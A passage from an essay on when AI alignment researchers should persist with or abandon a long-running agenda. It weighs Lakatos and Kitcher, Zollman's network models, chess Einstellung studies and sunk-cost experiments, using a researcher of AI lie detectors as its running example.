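Of these defences, Doody's probably describes research leaders best. Funders and colleagues cannot easily reconstruct why a leader backed an agenda eight years ago. If she closes it, they may conclude that she has poor judgement, even if the odds were good when she started. This gives her an incentive to continue that the field does not share, because other researchers need to know about her misfortune before they start similar work. So if Doody is right, a leader may be rational to stay, and funders should discount her optimism.

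Reputation can also help a group do its work. The four people who joined the researcher's team might not have come if she had a history of dropping projects, and she may want to hire again. Marginal Revolution adds Robert Nozick's argument that people who always follow through become more careful about what they take on. Weatherson is less impressed by such strategic reasons. He compares them to throwing your steering wheel out of the window to win a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. This works until circumstances change. In a field where a new model can invalidate an assumption within months, a reputation for never changing course seems worth less than one for finishing projects that still make sense.

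### Tradition, and when to give up on it

The arguments so far concern individual researchers. Thomas Kuhn, whose remark about newcomers supports the case against veterans, also gave one of the best-known arguments for commitment across a whole field. In *The Essential Tension*, a lecture from 1959, he said that scientists need to be both traditionalists and iconoclasts. Someone has to know a tradition thoroughly, and expect it to work, to notice where it fails and take the failure seriously. A specialist who gets a strange result and has ruled out every ordinary mistake knows that she has found something, while a casual user of the theory will assume that she made a mistake.

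Kuhn added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the professional group must show both qualities, not each scientist. This makes the lecture easier to reconcile with his remark about newcomers. Veterans establish that a problem persists, and people less attached to the old framework are more likely to replace it. On this view, a committed researcher is useful even if her agenda is wrong, as long as she pursues it far enough to show exactly where it fails and then reports the failure.

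Kuhn gave no rule for when to stop. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to supply one in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if its members adjust it only to fit what others have already found.

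When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury strayed too, and he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier made the same kind of move both times, so nobody could judge his commitment until observers had searched for the planets.

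For the researcher with the detector, the hard core is her belief that deception leaves a readable trace, and her choice of training data belongs to the protective belt. After the detector failed on the large model, she might say that the training data lacked variety. If she also predicts that more varied data will let the detector catch a kind of lie nobody planted, and it does, her agenda is progressive in Lakatos's sense. If she adjusts the data until the detector passes the test it failed, and can predict nothing else, her agenda is degenerating.

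Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that this standard doesn't help scientists decide whether to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover, so scientists who stay with it are not irrational. But Lakatos set no limit on how long they may wait, and a scientist who may wait ten years can always ask why she should not wait eleven. Feyerabend thought a limit would not help either, because some programme could recover soon after it ran out. Lakatos himself had discussed William Prout's 1815 proposal that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it, but a century later chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different masses, each close to a whole number.

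Lakatos argued in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that people may rationally play a risky game so long as they do not deceive themselves about the risk, which requires admitting how badly the programme is doing. He also thought that journals should refuse to publish papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them, but this leaves scientists to decide for themselves whether to continue.

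Feyerabend is right that a record of failure cannot set a stopping date, but a deadline can. In the calculation above, T is finite, so every year of waiting leaves less time for the alternative. It did little harm that Prout's supporters were wrong for a century, because nothing depended on the atomic weight of chlorine. Alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems within ten years cannot wait that long. They can use Lakatos's distinction to decide whether to raise or lower a, and the deadline to work out how much time they have to act on that revision.

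### How a field divides its labour

Philip Kitcher made the argument about groups more precise in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He compared how a community should divide its members among rival methods with what happens if each member simply chooses the method most likely to succeed. In a small example in the spirit of his model, twenty researchers can choose between two approaches, A and B, at most one of which can work. If all twenty choose A, the chance of success is 60 per cent. If two work on B instead, A's chance falls only to 59.5 per cent and B has a 7 per cent chance, so the field's overall chance rises to 66.5 per cent. But if everyone simply joins the approach most likely to succeed, they all choose A.

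Kitcher suggested that less noble motives can fix this. Suppose that researchers want credit and that those on the winning side share it equally. Each of the twenty people on A can expect a twentieth of 60 per cent, or 3 points. If one person alone on B has a 4 per cent chance, someone who wants credit will move there. A second person can expect 3.5 points on B, which is still more than on A. If three people on B had a 9 per cent chance between them, the third would get less than by staying on A, so the movement stops at two without anyone being stubborn.

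Credit is much less effective at drawing researchers to a radical bet. Suppose there is also an approach C, on which a lone researcher has a 1 per cent chance of success. Moving one person from A to C would lower the field's chance of success on A by about 0.4 percentage points and add 1 point on C, so somebody should move. But that person would give up more than 3 points of expected credit on A for 1 on C. She will move only if success on C would earn her over three times as much credit as success on A, or if she overestimates her chances. A founder who overrates her own agenda may therefore be doing what the field needs, even if her reasons would not hold up under scrutiny.

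Kevin Zollman studied how long such divisions last in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that did not show them. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. Because Palmer's misleading result had reached almost everyone, hardly anyone was still doing the research that could correct it.

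Zollman's model is a computer simulation of this problem. Each researcher can use either of two methods, and does not know how often each one succeeds. In every round she uses the method that she currently expects to do better. She then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, updates her beliefs and chooses again. The model represents her belief about a method by two numbers, α and β, which act like successes and failures that she has already seen. She expects the method to succeed at the rate α/(α + β), and after s successes in n new trials she expects

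(α + s)/(α + β + n).

Small starting numbers make her flexible and large ones make her stubborn, even if she expects the same success rate.

A simplified version of the model shows what stubbornness does. Everyone knows that the old method works half the time. The new one works 55 per cent of the time, but they don't know that. A flexible researcher starts with α = 3 and β = 1, so she expects the new method to work 75 per cent of the time. Only three of the first ten trials succeed, so her estimate falls to 6/14, or 43 per cent, and she returns to the old method. If all her colleagues are equally flexible and see the same ten trials, they return to it too. Nobody then tries the new method again or finds out that the ten trials were bad luck.

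Now suppose one colleague has starting values of 300 and 100. She also expects 75 per cent, but after the same ten trials her estimate is still 74 per cent, so she keeps using the method. Over her next thousand trials she has about 550 successes. The flexible researchers see these results, their estimate rises to about 55 per cent, and they return to the method. The group has found the better method because one member reacted too little to the early failures.

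If the new method worked only 45 per cent of the time, the same colleague would need about 2,000 trials to give it up. One person can persist that long without much harm, since the rest of the group will be using the better method. If everyone had her starting beliefs, the whole group would spend those trials on the worse method.

Zollman found that a group can keep testing both methods if its members communicate less or start with extreme beliefs. When he combined the two, the disagreement lasted indefinitely and the group failed to settle on the truth. He concluded that a group needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for evidence to build up and then ends.

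His stubborn researchers are also unusually honest. They count every result at full weight and publish it, and they differ from their colleagues only in needing more evidence to change their minds. A researcher who explains away each failure with a new excuse is not stubborn in this sense, because she would still hold her view after 2,000 trials, or even 20,000.

### How far to trust the model

In a related result, Zollman found that groups whose members communicate less can be more reliable. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of the model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that this holds only in a narrow range, where learning is especially hard because the two options are nearly equal, the group is small or each round brings little data. Outside that range, groups that share everything are about as reliable and reach an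 answer faster.

Their criticism concerns communication, but it should apply to stubbornness too. Stubborn members help by keeping the group from abandoning the better option too soon, which rarely happens when data are plentiful and clear. The case for stubborn alignment researchers is therefore strongest for small agendas with noisy results. Many alignment agendas fit that description, but some don't meet the model's assumption that results arrive every round and mean the same thing to everyone. If a theorist gets no clear result for ten years, her colleagues have nothing to update on, and her persistence cannot bring them back to the agenda.

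Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor later tested whether groups can also benefit from people who do not treat evidence fairly. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), they simulated researchers who were less likely to take in results that clashed with their beliefs. A moderate bias often improved the group's learning, for the same reason as in Zollman's model. A stronger bias, where researchers shut out such results altogether, could leave the group permanently divided. The finding fits real people better than Zollman's, since hardly anyone weighs every result fully. But it comes from a simulation, and nobody knows where a given alignment researcher would fall on its scale of bias.

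The models also leave out rank. Each simulated researcher chooses only her own agenda, whereas the head of a laboratory also chooses for her staff and may influence which agendas funders support. If she is stubborn, she may keep twenty people on her agenda who would otherwise have pursued different ones. A field benefits from stubbornness when a few stubborn researchers hold different views, and a single stubborn leader with a large budget can remove that variety.

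### Why a radical bet may need someone who will not quit early

The agenda described earlier, with a 1 in 10 chance of being workable and a 1 in 10 chance each year of succeeding if it is, fairly represents a radical bet. A field in which everyone abandons such bets after three years will succeed with only 27 per cent of the workable ones, compared with 79 per cent if everyone stays for fifteen years. Three years without success are also only weak evidence that a bet is unworkable.

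Leaving early is still the better policy when good bets are plentiful and switching takes little effort. A researcher who could start an equally good new bet every three years, with no retraining, would have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one success in fifteen years, compared with 8 per cent for someone who stuck with the first.

Persistence is the better strategy when good projects are so scarce that the next one would be much worse than the first, or when a project needs years of preparation before it can succeed. If researchers must spend five years building tools before the first real test, a field of people who quit after three years will never reach that test, however many projects they start. Their radical ideas will be recorded as failures even though nobody tested them.

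A reasonable person may leave during those five years, because she has no results and can see other work that would earn her more credit. The people who stay are likely to be those who overrate the idea or have invested too much to give it up. For the same reasons, they are slow to leave once the tools exist and the tests start to fail. By then the field needs them to stop, or at least to publish the failures plainly enough that their colleagues stop pursuing the idea.

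## Does deeper expertise make people miss better solutions?

Much of the evidence that experience can make people miss better ideas goes back to Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked volunteers to measure out water with three jars of fixed sizes. In the first puzzle, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then fills A once and C twice from it, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves the next four puzzles.

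The next puzzles have a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but the solver could just fill the 23 jar and pour off 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80 per cent of the volunteers missed the shortcut. A later puzzle has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here the recipe gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. Of the people who had practised the recipe on five puzzles, 64 per cent failed, against 5 per cent of a control group who had not practised it.

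The effect is not always so large. Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, gave the puzzles to 129 American students, some on paper and some on a computer. Depending on the group, between 6 and 22 per cent failed the puzzle that defeats the recipe. Among people still using the recipe at the end of the practice puzzles, which is the fairest comparison, 56 per cent of a group from 1942 failed, but only 14 per cent of the later students did. To explain the difference, Luchins and Luchins suggested that more of the later students were taking technical subjects, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students may have read about the experiment. The students did best on paper with plenty of time.

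Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, report that more practice with puzzles solved by one method hinders people's later performance on the task. This may not apply to someone who has spent eight years on one agenda, because repeating one method does not make a person an expert. An expert will have learned many methods and some of the cases where each one fails.

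### Chess masters and the smothered mate

Psychologists can use chess to test people with that wider knowledge, because every serious player has an Elo rating, a number calculated from results against other rated players. The average rating is 1500, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 200 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, only about one player in 700 is rated above 2100, which is three standard deviations above the average.

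In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma showed six chess players positions with a familiar good move and a less familiar better one. They chose the better move only 11 per cent of the time. A matched group saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar idea no longer worked, and they found the better move 69 per cent of the time. Few of the players were strong, so Saariluoma could not say whether the best players would make the same mistake.

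Bilalić and his colleagues tested this by giving 34 chess experts a position with two solutions. One was a smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud. All of them saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find the three-move checkmate went on to a second version, in which a black bishop stood on a different square and ruled out the smothered mate. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second version.

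| Group | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the three-move mate with the smothered mate available | Found it without the smothered mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | – | 13% |
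| Class C | 0 | 8 | – | 0% |

The experts who missed the shorter mate were capable of finding it, since they all did once the familiar one was removed. They had also searched no less than the grandmasters, who found it after a median of 7 seconds' further search, while the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9.

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by asking how much weaker a player had to be to do as badly without the distraction as an expert did with it. In the table, international masters with the smothered mate in view did about as well as Class A players without it (50 and 63 per cent), and masters did about as well as Class B players (18 and 13 per cent). In each case the gap in skill is three standard deviations, which means the weaker player would have almost no chance of winning a game against the stronger one.

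This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The 13 per cent is one player out of eight, and candidate masters matched Class C players only because both groups failed completely, scoring 0 per cent. A second experiment supports the estimate better. Another 36 experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of four positions. Grandmasters and international masters together succeeded 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. The weaker players, again without the familiar move to distract them, scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent. The gap is again about three standard deviations, now with scores well above zero, although the same 24 weaker players provided the comparison in both experiments.

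The familiar idea made experts do much worse than they otherwise would have, but never worse than novices facing the same position. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position, with the smothered mate available, to several players below candidate master. All of them missed the shorter mate, and the strongest experts did best.

With the water jars, by contrast, people without practice did far better than people with it, probably because anybody can subtract 3 from 28, whereas seeing a three-move checkmate takes years of training. Experience is therefore most likely to hurt people when the better idea needs no special knowledge. When it does, newcomers avoid the distraction but can't find the answer either.

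### How strong the best players' immunity is

All six grandmasters in the first experiment found the shorter mate, but six is a small sample. If grandmasters in general found it only 60 per cent of the time, all six would still find it in about one such experiment in twenty.

In a third, harder experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in a particular line of play: five grandmasters, four masters and three candidate masters. In the first position, a standard plan was correct. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, which made the plan bad. The specialists knew about this exception, and all of them rejected the plan. The third position kept that piece on the same square but changed other pieces so that the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and nobody else did.

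Most of the players who failed had thought of the right plan but dismissed it because the position contained the feature that had ruled it out before. The successful grandmasters were dissatisfied with their other options too, so they returned to the plan and worked through it properly.

This resembles a mistake in research more than the smothered mate does. A field may reject an approach for a good reason, such as existing models being too weak for it, and keep rejecting it after the models have improved. A veteran who remembers the rejection better than the reason for it is at risk of doing this. A newcomer who never learned of the rejection might try the approach, but might equally try twenty others that are still as bad as before.

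Experts also underestimate how easily other experts go wrong. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions from the first experiment to twelve players with an average rating of 2231 and asked them how many players at each level would find the shorter one. They predicted 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, and one said "No Master would miss" it. The true figures were 50, 18 and 0 per cent. The twelve players already knew the shorter solution, which must have made it seem easier to find.

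A critic of an alignment agenda is in a similar position. Once he thinks he has a better idea, he will find it hard to believe that a competent person could have looked for one and missed it. He may then conclude that the senior researcher is avoiding the truth or protecting her career, when the idea has never occurred to her.

### What players look at, and when they let go

The chess players said they were searching for a shorter mate, and an eye-tracking study of candidate masters by the same team suggests they believed it. After spotting the smothered mate, the players kept looking mainly at the squares involved in it and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. When the experimenters revealed the answer, one player said, "No, it is impossible", and insisted he must be looking at a different problem, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to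 a Better One*.

The smothered mate continued to distract experts after it was no longer possible. Bilalić and colleagues report in their review of this work that experts who had first seen the version with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, while experts of similar strength who had not seen the first version took 37. A researcher who has just dropped an approach may similarly keep looking at the new problem in the old way for a while, although the 41-second difference doesn't show how long that would last.

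Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices and varied how good the familiar move was. In one position, it was good but not the best. The eight experts and eight novices who chose it kept looking at the part of the board it involved until they answered. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups shifted their attention away from it.

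Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players can see that it fails and so have a reason to look for another, but when it is a good move they have no such reason. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because the familiar move was good in only one position, which always came before the three where it was a blunder. By the time players reached those three, they may have become more suspicious of obvious attacks.

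One position in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues complicates the explanation. The familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13 per cent of candidate masters found the right one. Even among grandmasters and international masters, the success rate fell to 75 per cent. Presumably the loss was harder to see in advance than in Sheridan and Reingold's blunders. So to reject a bad familiar idea, the player has to be able to see that it is bad before committing to it.

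For most of her eight years, the researcher who builds lie detectors was like a chess player who has already found a good move. Her detectors improved every year, and nothing suggested that she should look for another approach. If they had failed outright, she would have found it much easier to consider alternatives. Her newest detector has now failed on a large model, but that feedback is much less clear than losing a queen. If she can blame the training data, she may keep believing that her approach is good and just needs more work.

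Sheridan and Reingold also warn against inferring too much from where people look. Experts who found the best move often glanced back at the familiar region, apparently to work out how their new plan would affect the pieces there. Similarly, a researcher who keeps returning to her old agenda may be stuck, or she may be checking what a new idea means for it.

### Bridge players, bartenders and baseball fans

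People who argue that expertise makes people rigid often cite Frensch and Sternberg (1989), who had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Experts had more trouble than novices with deep changes to the game's structure, but less trouble with changes to its appearance. The experts still played better than the novices overall.

In *Expertise as mental set* (1998), Wiley tested people with different amounts of baseball knowledge on puzzles that involve finding one word that goes with several others. The words might be "plate", "broken" and "shot", which all go with "glass", but a baseball fan may get stuck on "home plate". People who knew more about baseball did worse when that knowledge suggested a wrong answer.

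Hecht and Proffitt (1995) asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Bartenders and waitresses, who handle full glasses all day, were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. But when Vasta and colleagues (1997) repeated the study with tighter controls, they found the opposite. Tenney (2026) points out that articles often cite the first result without the second, and names Dane's 2010 article as an example. Tenney thought this conflict made a large new replication in the field worthwhile. Until the conflict is resolved, the bartender result is poor evidence that experience impairs judgement.

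Bilalić and colleagues object more generally that all three studies tested people outside their expertise. Bridge with new rules is a new game at which nobody is yet an expert. A bartender is an expert at serving drinks, not at judging angles, and a baseball fan has no special skill at word puzzles. On this view, the studies show that knowledge can hinder people when they move to a neighbouring task, but not that experts are inflexible in their own field.

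The objection is sound, but it makes the studies more relevant to radical bets, because a researcher who attempts one is often moving to a neighbouring task. If she leaves lie detection to work on how AI systems bargain with one another, she will resemble the bridge experts in the altered game. Her old habits will cause some mistakes that a newcomer wouldn't make, but she may still do better overall. The objection applies less well to the tax practitioners mentioned earlier, whose performance fell when experimenters introduced new rules, because keeping up with new rules is an ordinary part of their job.

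More recent work has also found that the answer depends on the problem. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) revisited when chess experts trust their intuition and found that their choices varied with both the task and their skill. Psychologists have also begun to study the Einstellung effect in fields closer to AI research. In *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023) trace some recurring mistakes in code to programmers' habitual ways of solving problems, and set out to test the effect experimentally.

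### From minutes at a board to years on an agenda

The chess experiments do not measure how often experts miss better ideas in their ordinary work, because the experimenters chose positions in which the familiar move was misleading. Most positions are not like that, and a player who distrusted every familiar move would play badly and run out of time. Even in the second experiment, all 36 experts solved an easier fifth position with the familiar move in view. Although 82 per cent of masters failed in one difficult position, masters may still be right nearly all the time.

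A chess player who misses a move has also looked for it for only a few seconds. A researcher has years, during which she reads other people's papers, argues with colleagues and sees her own results change. Suppose that she has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a better approach each time she reviews her plans, and that she reviews them twice a month. If each review were a fresh start, her chance of having noticed it after eight years would be

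1 − 0.99^192 ≈ 0.85.

A blind spot like that of the chess players would then usually disappear without any help.

But the reviews are not independent if the same schema directs her attention every time. Bilalić and colleagues mention research on puzzles in which people kept returning to a method that had repeatedly failed. If the researcher starts every review by asking what is wrong with the training data, she may learn little more from 192 reviews than from one. The number of years matters less than whether anything in those years made her start from a different question.

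The introduction to *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes between short-term and long-term mental sets. People form a short-term set by repeating one solution, and it is a temporary by-product of practice. A long-term set comes from expertise and appears when a problem resembles earlier ones. Luchins produced a short-term set in a few minutes, while the chess masters already had a long-term one when they arrived. A researcher can have both. After a month of cleaning data, she may see every problem as a data problem, and that will probably pass. But her belief that deception leaves a readable trace will come back whenever a result looks like one she has seen before.

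The chess results probably carry over best to the small decisions that make up a research agenda. A researcher decides within minutes how to read an odd result, which experiment to run next and which objection deserves an answer. A familiar idea comes to mind first and is usually good enough, and nobody tells her afterwards when a better one was available. Hundreds of such decisions could keep her on the same agenda for years without her ever deliberately choosing to stay.

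The chess results apply much less well to the choice between known agendas. The players who missed the three-move mate had not thought of it, but a senior alignment researcher has usually heard of the main alternatives to her work and can describe their weaknesses at length. If she stays with her agenda, she is rejecting those alternatives, so the Einstellung effect in its strict sense cannot be the reason. Only the third chess experiment, in which players considered the right plan but dismissed it too quickly, resembles her situation.

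Bilalić and colleagues propose that the same mechanism also leads scientists to ignore evidence against their favourite theories, but not all of their examples fit it. One, which Scientific American retells from Stephen Jay Gould, concerns Paul Broca, a nineteenth-century French neurologist. Broca found that French brains were smaller on average than German ones and explained the gap by a difference in body size, but he made no such correction when he found that women's brains were smaller than men's. He can't have failed to think of the correction, because he had already used it. He applied it only where he disliked the result, so the cause seems to be motive. An alignment researcher who questions the proxy tasks of every agenda except her own would be making the same mistake, and helping her notice alternatives would not correct it.

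### Does alignment have grandmasters?

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". If that holds for alignment, the most senior researchers should be best placed to spot a radical idea, and those with a few years' experience, who have learned the standard approaches but little else, would be most likely to miss one.

The conclusion depends on what makes a grandmaster flexible. Bilalić and colleagues favour the explanation that the strongest players have stored a very large number of finely distinguished patterns, including rare ones, so the less familiar solution comes to mind within the few seconds they spend looking. They built this store over thousands of games, each with a clear result. A player who relied on a bad pattern lost games because of it and had a chance to correct it.

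An alignment researcher can acquire something like a master's store of patterns if her work gives her quick results. Someone who has tested a hundred ways of training detectors on successive models, and has seen most of them fail, may well have one for that kind of work. Unlike a colleague fresh from a doctorate, she will recognise when an unusual method is worth trying.

Nobody has a grandmaster's depth of experience with aligning systems more capable than their supervisors, since no attempt has yet reached an outcome. Fifteen years of theorising about the problem may be more like a long run of practice puzzles, because the theorist has used the same method many times but has never reached a puzzle where it fails, such as the one with jars of 28, 76 and 3.

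A researcher's reputation is a poorer measure of skill than a chess player's rating. An Elo rating comes from results against opponents who were trying to win, while a senior researcher's standing comes largely from colleagues, many of whom share her assumptions. Even if we could rank the field's leaders by true skill, we wouldn't know how high the best of them would come on a scale like Elo's. They might be at the level of candidate masters, who are much better than almost everyone else who plays chess, yet none of the eleven candidate masters found the three-move mate.

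There is little evidence outside chess that the very best experts avoid missing better solutions. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they saw the problem. One senior expert got it right, which fits the chess results but is only a single case.

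Whether senior researchers or newcomers are better placed to make a radical bet probably depends on what the bet requires. A new technique for reading a model's internal activity is like the three-move mate, since only someone with years of training is likely to think of it or recognise that it could work. Asking whether large models lie in the same way as small ones is more like the last jar puzzle, because it takes little training and a veteran may have stopped asking.

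## Does past investment hold people to a failing course, and more so with seniority?

A researcher who recognises a better idea may still have to give up her old agenda to pursue it. To study whether past investment makes this harder, psychologists have mostly asked students about imaginary companies, but one of the founding experiments used real ticket buyers. For the 1982–83 season, Arkes and Blumer arranged for the Ohio University Theater to charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8, in random order, for the same ten plays.

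Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples and counted the tickets that the rest used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, differences that could easily have arisen by chance.

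The result is less secure than its fame suggests. If paying more makes people attend more often, those who paid $8 should have attended less often than those who paid $13, but the two groups attended almost equally often. Price also had a significant effect only when Arkes and Blumer tested the first half of the season separately, not when they analyzed the whole season.

Their aircraft experiment found a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the money. Another 60 students read that the company had built nothing yet and that an employee wanted to spend its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, and only 10 of them would have approved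 the spending.

The two stories differ in more than past spending, because a plane built from scratch for $1 million may sound like a worse product than a $10 million one. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price of the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But that was ten times what the company would have needed to finish the old plane. Neither version of the new-plane story matched the old-plane story on both the remaining cost and the value of the finished product.

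Past spending also made people more optimistic. Students who read about the nearly finished plane gave it a 41 per cent chance of financial success, about a fifth higher than the 34 per cent from those who read about the new one. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. These students had only read a paragraph about somebody else's money, so it is quite plausible that a researcher would overrate her own agenda by 30 per cent after eight years.

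### Does it matter who made the first decision?

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, found that people put more money into a failing option when they had chosen it themselves. He had 240 business students role-play an investment decision, and varied whether they were responsible for an earlier decision and whether it had turned out well. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes the standard form of the task. A participant acts as a chief executive and funds either consumer or industrial products, learns how the chosen option performed, and then divides a further sum between the two. Other participants hear that a predecessor made the original choice.

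Of the founding experiments, Staw's is the closest to the situation of someone who started an agenda, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists that failure and one mixed result among replications of Staw's experiment. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported his findings.

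Responsibility had a clearer effect when people played for money. In an experiment from *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, 51 people each played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. At each stage they could spend points to reveal another card, or quit and keep the rest. In half the rounds, the computer made the opening investments for them. Players were more likely to continue when they had made those investments themselves, even after the analysis allowed for their chance of losing. In two further experiments, players continued more often after their own bets than after bets that an algorithm had chosen optimally.

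Players who took over somebody else's bets also made mistakes. They were more likely to quit hands worth playing. So if a founder stays with an agenda and her successor drops it, the successor may be the one who is wrong.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, offered a different explanation for Staw's result. People who choose an option usually like it better than people who inherit it, and they may continue for that reason rather than to defend themselves. In the 2008 data, preference for the original option accounted for the whole effect of responsibility. In the poker experiments, responsibility and preference each made people more likely to continue.

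When judging founders, it matters why they stick with an agenda. A founder who simply prefers hers may have good reasons to, but one who is protecting her self-esteem may become more committed after bad results than after good ones.

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) did a meta-analysis, combining the results of many studies on the causes of escalation. Initial preference had a small effect, which they judged too weak to fully explain the effect of responsibility. They also found no more escalation in studies where participants made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them. This fits poorly with both explanations, because someone who made the choice should prefer it more and also feel more need to defend it.

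Evidence from real loans gives more support to the idea that the original decision maker is a problem. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions and found less escalation when a bank changed the person in charge. But some lenders resisted downgrading a risky borrower when a downgrade would bring outside intervention, and then committed more to that borrower. A laboratory head who expects a bad result to trigger a review has a similar reason to call the result inconclusive.

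### Why a founder might differ from someone who joined

Suppose one of the lie-detection researcher's staff joined in the first month. He has worked on the agenda for eight years, as long as she has, but it was her idea. He may find it easier to leave than she does, depending on why past investment affects people.

If the cause is self-justification, she should find it harder, because the failure counts against her original judgement. He has less to defend, although he did decide to join. A new head of the laboratory should find it easiest.

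If people mainly dislike waste, the two should be about equally reluctant to stop, since each would waste eight years. Arkes and Blumer supported this explanation with a story about someone who has heated two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later repeated three related studies and replicated two.

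Dislike of waste can also affect people who had no part in the original decision. Arkes and Blumer retold the aircraft story about a company called Acme, so that students were advising somebody else, and most of the effect of past spending remained. The share who would finish the nearly complete plane fell from 85 to 64 per cent, but the share who would start a new plane also fell, from 17 to 5 per cent. Past spending therefore raised support by 69 percentage points when students imagined running the company and by 58 when they did not, so the fall from 85 to 64 per cent alone overstates the effect of personal involvement.

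A second comparison found even less difference. Students imagined that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. The expensive trip was chosen by 33 of 61 students (54%), compared with 44 of 86 (51%) when the trips were free prizes worth the same amounts. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

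People may also continue because the end seems close. Howard Garland found in 1990 that people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent increased. In that kind of experiment, a project that has spent more of its budget is also closer to completion, so either past spending or nearness to completion could explain the result. If nearness to completion is the cause, a student who joins the laboratory in its last year should be as reluctant to stop as its founder. A research agenda has no obvious end, but a researcher may always need just one more detector to finish a paper, and she could stay for another eight years by completing one nearly finished project after another.

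Concern for her reputation should make the founder more reluctant than the employee to drop the agenda, because outsiders connect it with her name. Reputation cannot be the only cause of persistence, since the poker players persisted while playing alone against a computer. But it could add to the other causes in a laboratory that depends on its founder's standing with funders.

The founder of a research agenda probably has more reasons to persist with it than someone who joined later, but the evidence that she will persist longer is fairly weak. The experiments give stronger evidence that past investment makes people persist than that having made the first decision adds to this effect.

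### How large the effect is

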